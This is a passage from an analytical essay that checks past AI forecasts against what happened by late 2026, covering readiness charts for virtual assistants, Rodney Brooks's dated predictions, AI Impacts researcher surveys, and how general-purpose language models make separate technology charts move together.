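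It is less clear how well the assistants work. OpenAI's *LifeVal* introduces a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a Korean summary, reports average scores on the benchmark's 169 tasks of 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that first powered Dots. GPT-5.6 had already scored 80.0%, so nearly all of the gain came before Astra. The summary adds that OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks or the scoring method, so outsiders can't repeat the test or compare other companies' models.

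An average of about 80% is too low for an assistant that spends money without asking, but it may be fine for one that drafts an email or finds three nurseries for a parent to choose from. The Commission's top level also includes understanding irony, emotion and tone of voice, and some voice agents still rely mostly on the words. A rating of 7–9 allows for this. Read literally, the overlay would have put the technology only at the middle of that range in 2040.

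Cost delayed wider use more than readiness did. Dots were at first available only on more expensive plans, including one at $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A month earlier, an OpenAI executive had said that this would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI now sends some tasks to cheaper models, and says that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. Dots were already in regular use in September, so the price cut let more people have one but did not change the TRL.

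Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had warned that a technology that is ready for use may still fail. Their example was Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office and put people off assistants for years. They also described "hyper-adoption", the idea that people take up new technology faster than they used to. Electricity took 70 years to reach mass use, and the internet took 20. Muse's first weeks fit that idea, but three months is too short to tell whether people will keep using it.

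### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Other forecasters have given dates, which makes their predictions easier to check. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He gave many of them a "no earlier than" date because he thought most people were too optimistic.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened by December 2026 |
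|---|---|---|
| A limited driverless taxi service in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that takes passengers between any two points in its area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in actual use | 2025 | Chatbots now remember earlier conversations |
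| An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | 1X sells NEO for $20,000, but remote operators still help it |

Brooks predicted the number of cities well but was eight years too cautious about where a taxi could stop. Waymo was responsible for both results. Brooks had expected fixed pick-up points to make the problem much easier, but Waymo needed them less than he thought.

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date. It counts as correct even if the event never happens, so a forecaster can score well by choosing late dates. Brooks's record is more useful than one built that way, because some of his dates were close and one was wrong. The Commission's reading of steep curves is one-sided in the same way but gives no date.

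In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, Brooks ends the long tables. Fewer of the predicted dates remain, and Brooks writes that many things have gone in directions nobody expected. Such unexpected changes are a problem for any list of milestones, including the Commission's levels. The yearly updates will continue, with five newer predictions that run to 1 January 2036. Brooks first posted these on social media in March 2025 and repeated them three weeks later in the blog post *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

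One of these concerns driverless cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the success of driverless cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and picks the rate of human intervention as the key measure. This rate is a better test than the number of cities served, because a company can add cities while its remote staff do just as much work. The rate for Waymo's cars in California did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026.

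### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups. In 2016 it asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Each year below is the one by which the typical respondent thought AI had an even chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee | About 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but Physical Intelligence compared its robot with people operating robot arms, not with a shop worker |
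| Translate a language about as well as a person | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do this by the end of 2022 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |

The typical researcher was only a few years out on each of the first three, but got the order wrong. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry first and write essays last, but it wrote essays years before any robot could fold as well as a shop worker. The Commission made a similar mistake when it called self-driving cars promising and common sense a distant prospect. In both cases, experts underestimated how much a system could learn from text and overestimated how much of that would carry over to the physical world.

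Survey forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when asked about *occupations*, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that all would be fully automatable by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Both questions asked only what would be feasible, and adoption would take additional time.

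A chart avoids this problem because it shows what exists and doesn't require anyone to imagine the future. But someone has to define its levels, and the wording of a level can matter as much as the wording of a question.

### What general-purpose models do to the charts

Charting each technology separately treats each one as advancing more or less independently. That was reasonable in 2020, when translation, negotiation and expert systems each had its own researchers, methods and products. Language models have since raised the top level on several charts together.

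One consequence is that the charts are no longer separate pieces of evidence. If *n* charts move together with an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the five where language models made the most obvious difference: expert systems, translation, learning by demonstration, negotiation and virtual assistants. If their correlation were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the five would be worth about 1.2 independent charts. Someone who missed the importance of language models would have got all five wrong for the same reason, and someone who guessed it would have looked like a genius.

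General models also changed the order in which abilities reached users. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues described virtual assistants as products that combine other technologies. They left complex reasoning and difficult decisions out of the assistant's top level because expert systems and planning programs, which they charted separately, would handle those. They thought assistants might incorporate such programs once the programs were ready. Instead, the general model came first and already included much of the reasoning.

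The authors foresaw that a technology with many uses would attract more investment, but they didn't account for how spending on one charted technology could advance another, as spending on language models did for expert systems.

To use the charts for forecasting today, we would need to follow methods as well as products. For each level nobody has reached, we could ask which existing method is the best candidate, how fast it is improving on other tasks, and what it still lacks for this one. In 2020, asking those questions would have led us to GPT-3 for common sense and translation. It would have helped less with home robots, because nobody had yet shown that a model trained on web pictures and text could also control a robot arm.

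Products that share a model can become ready at different times. The model behind a Dot could also discuss a patient's rash, but it would need a state's permission to prescribe a cream. The same improvement in a model can therefore bring the technology in one chart to TRL 9 within months, while the technology in another still needs a regulator's approval or, for robots, recordings of movement.
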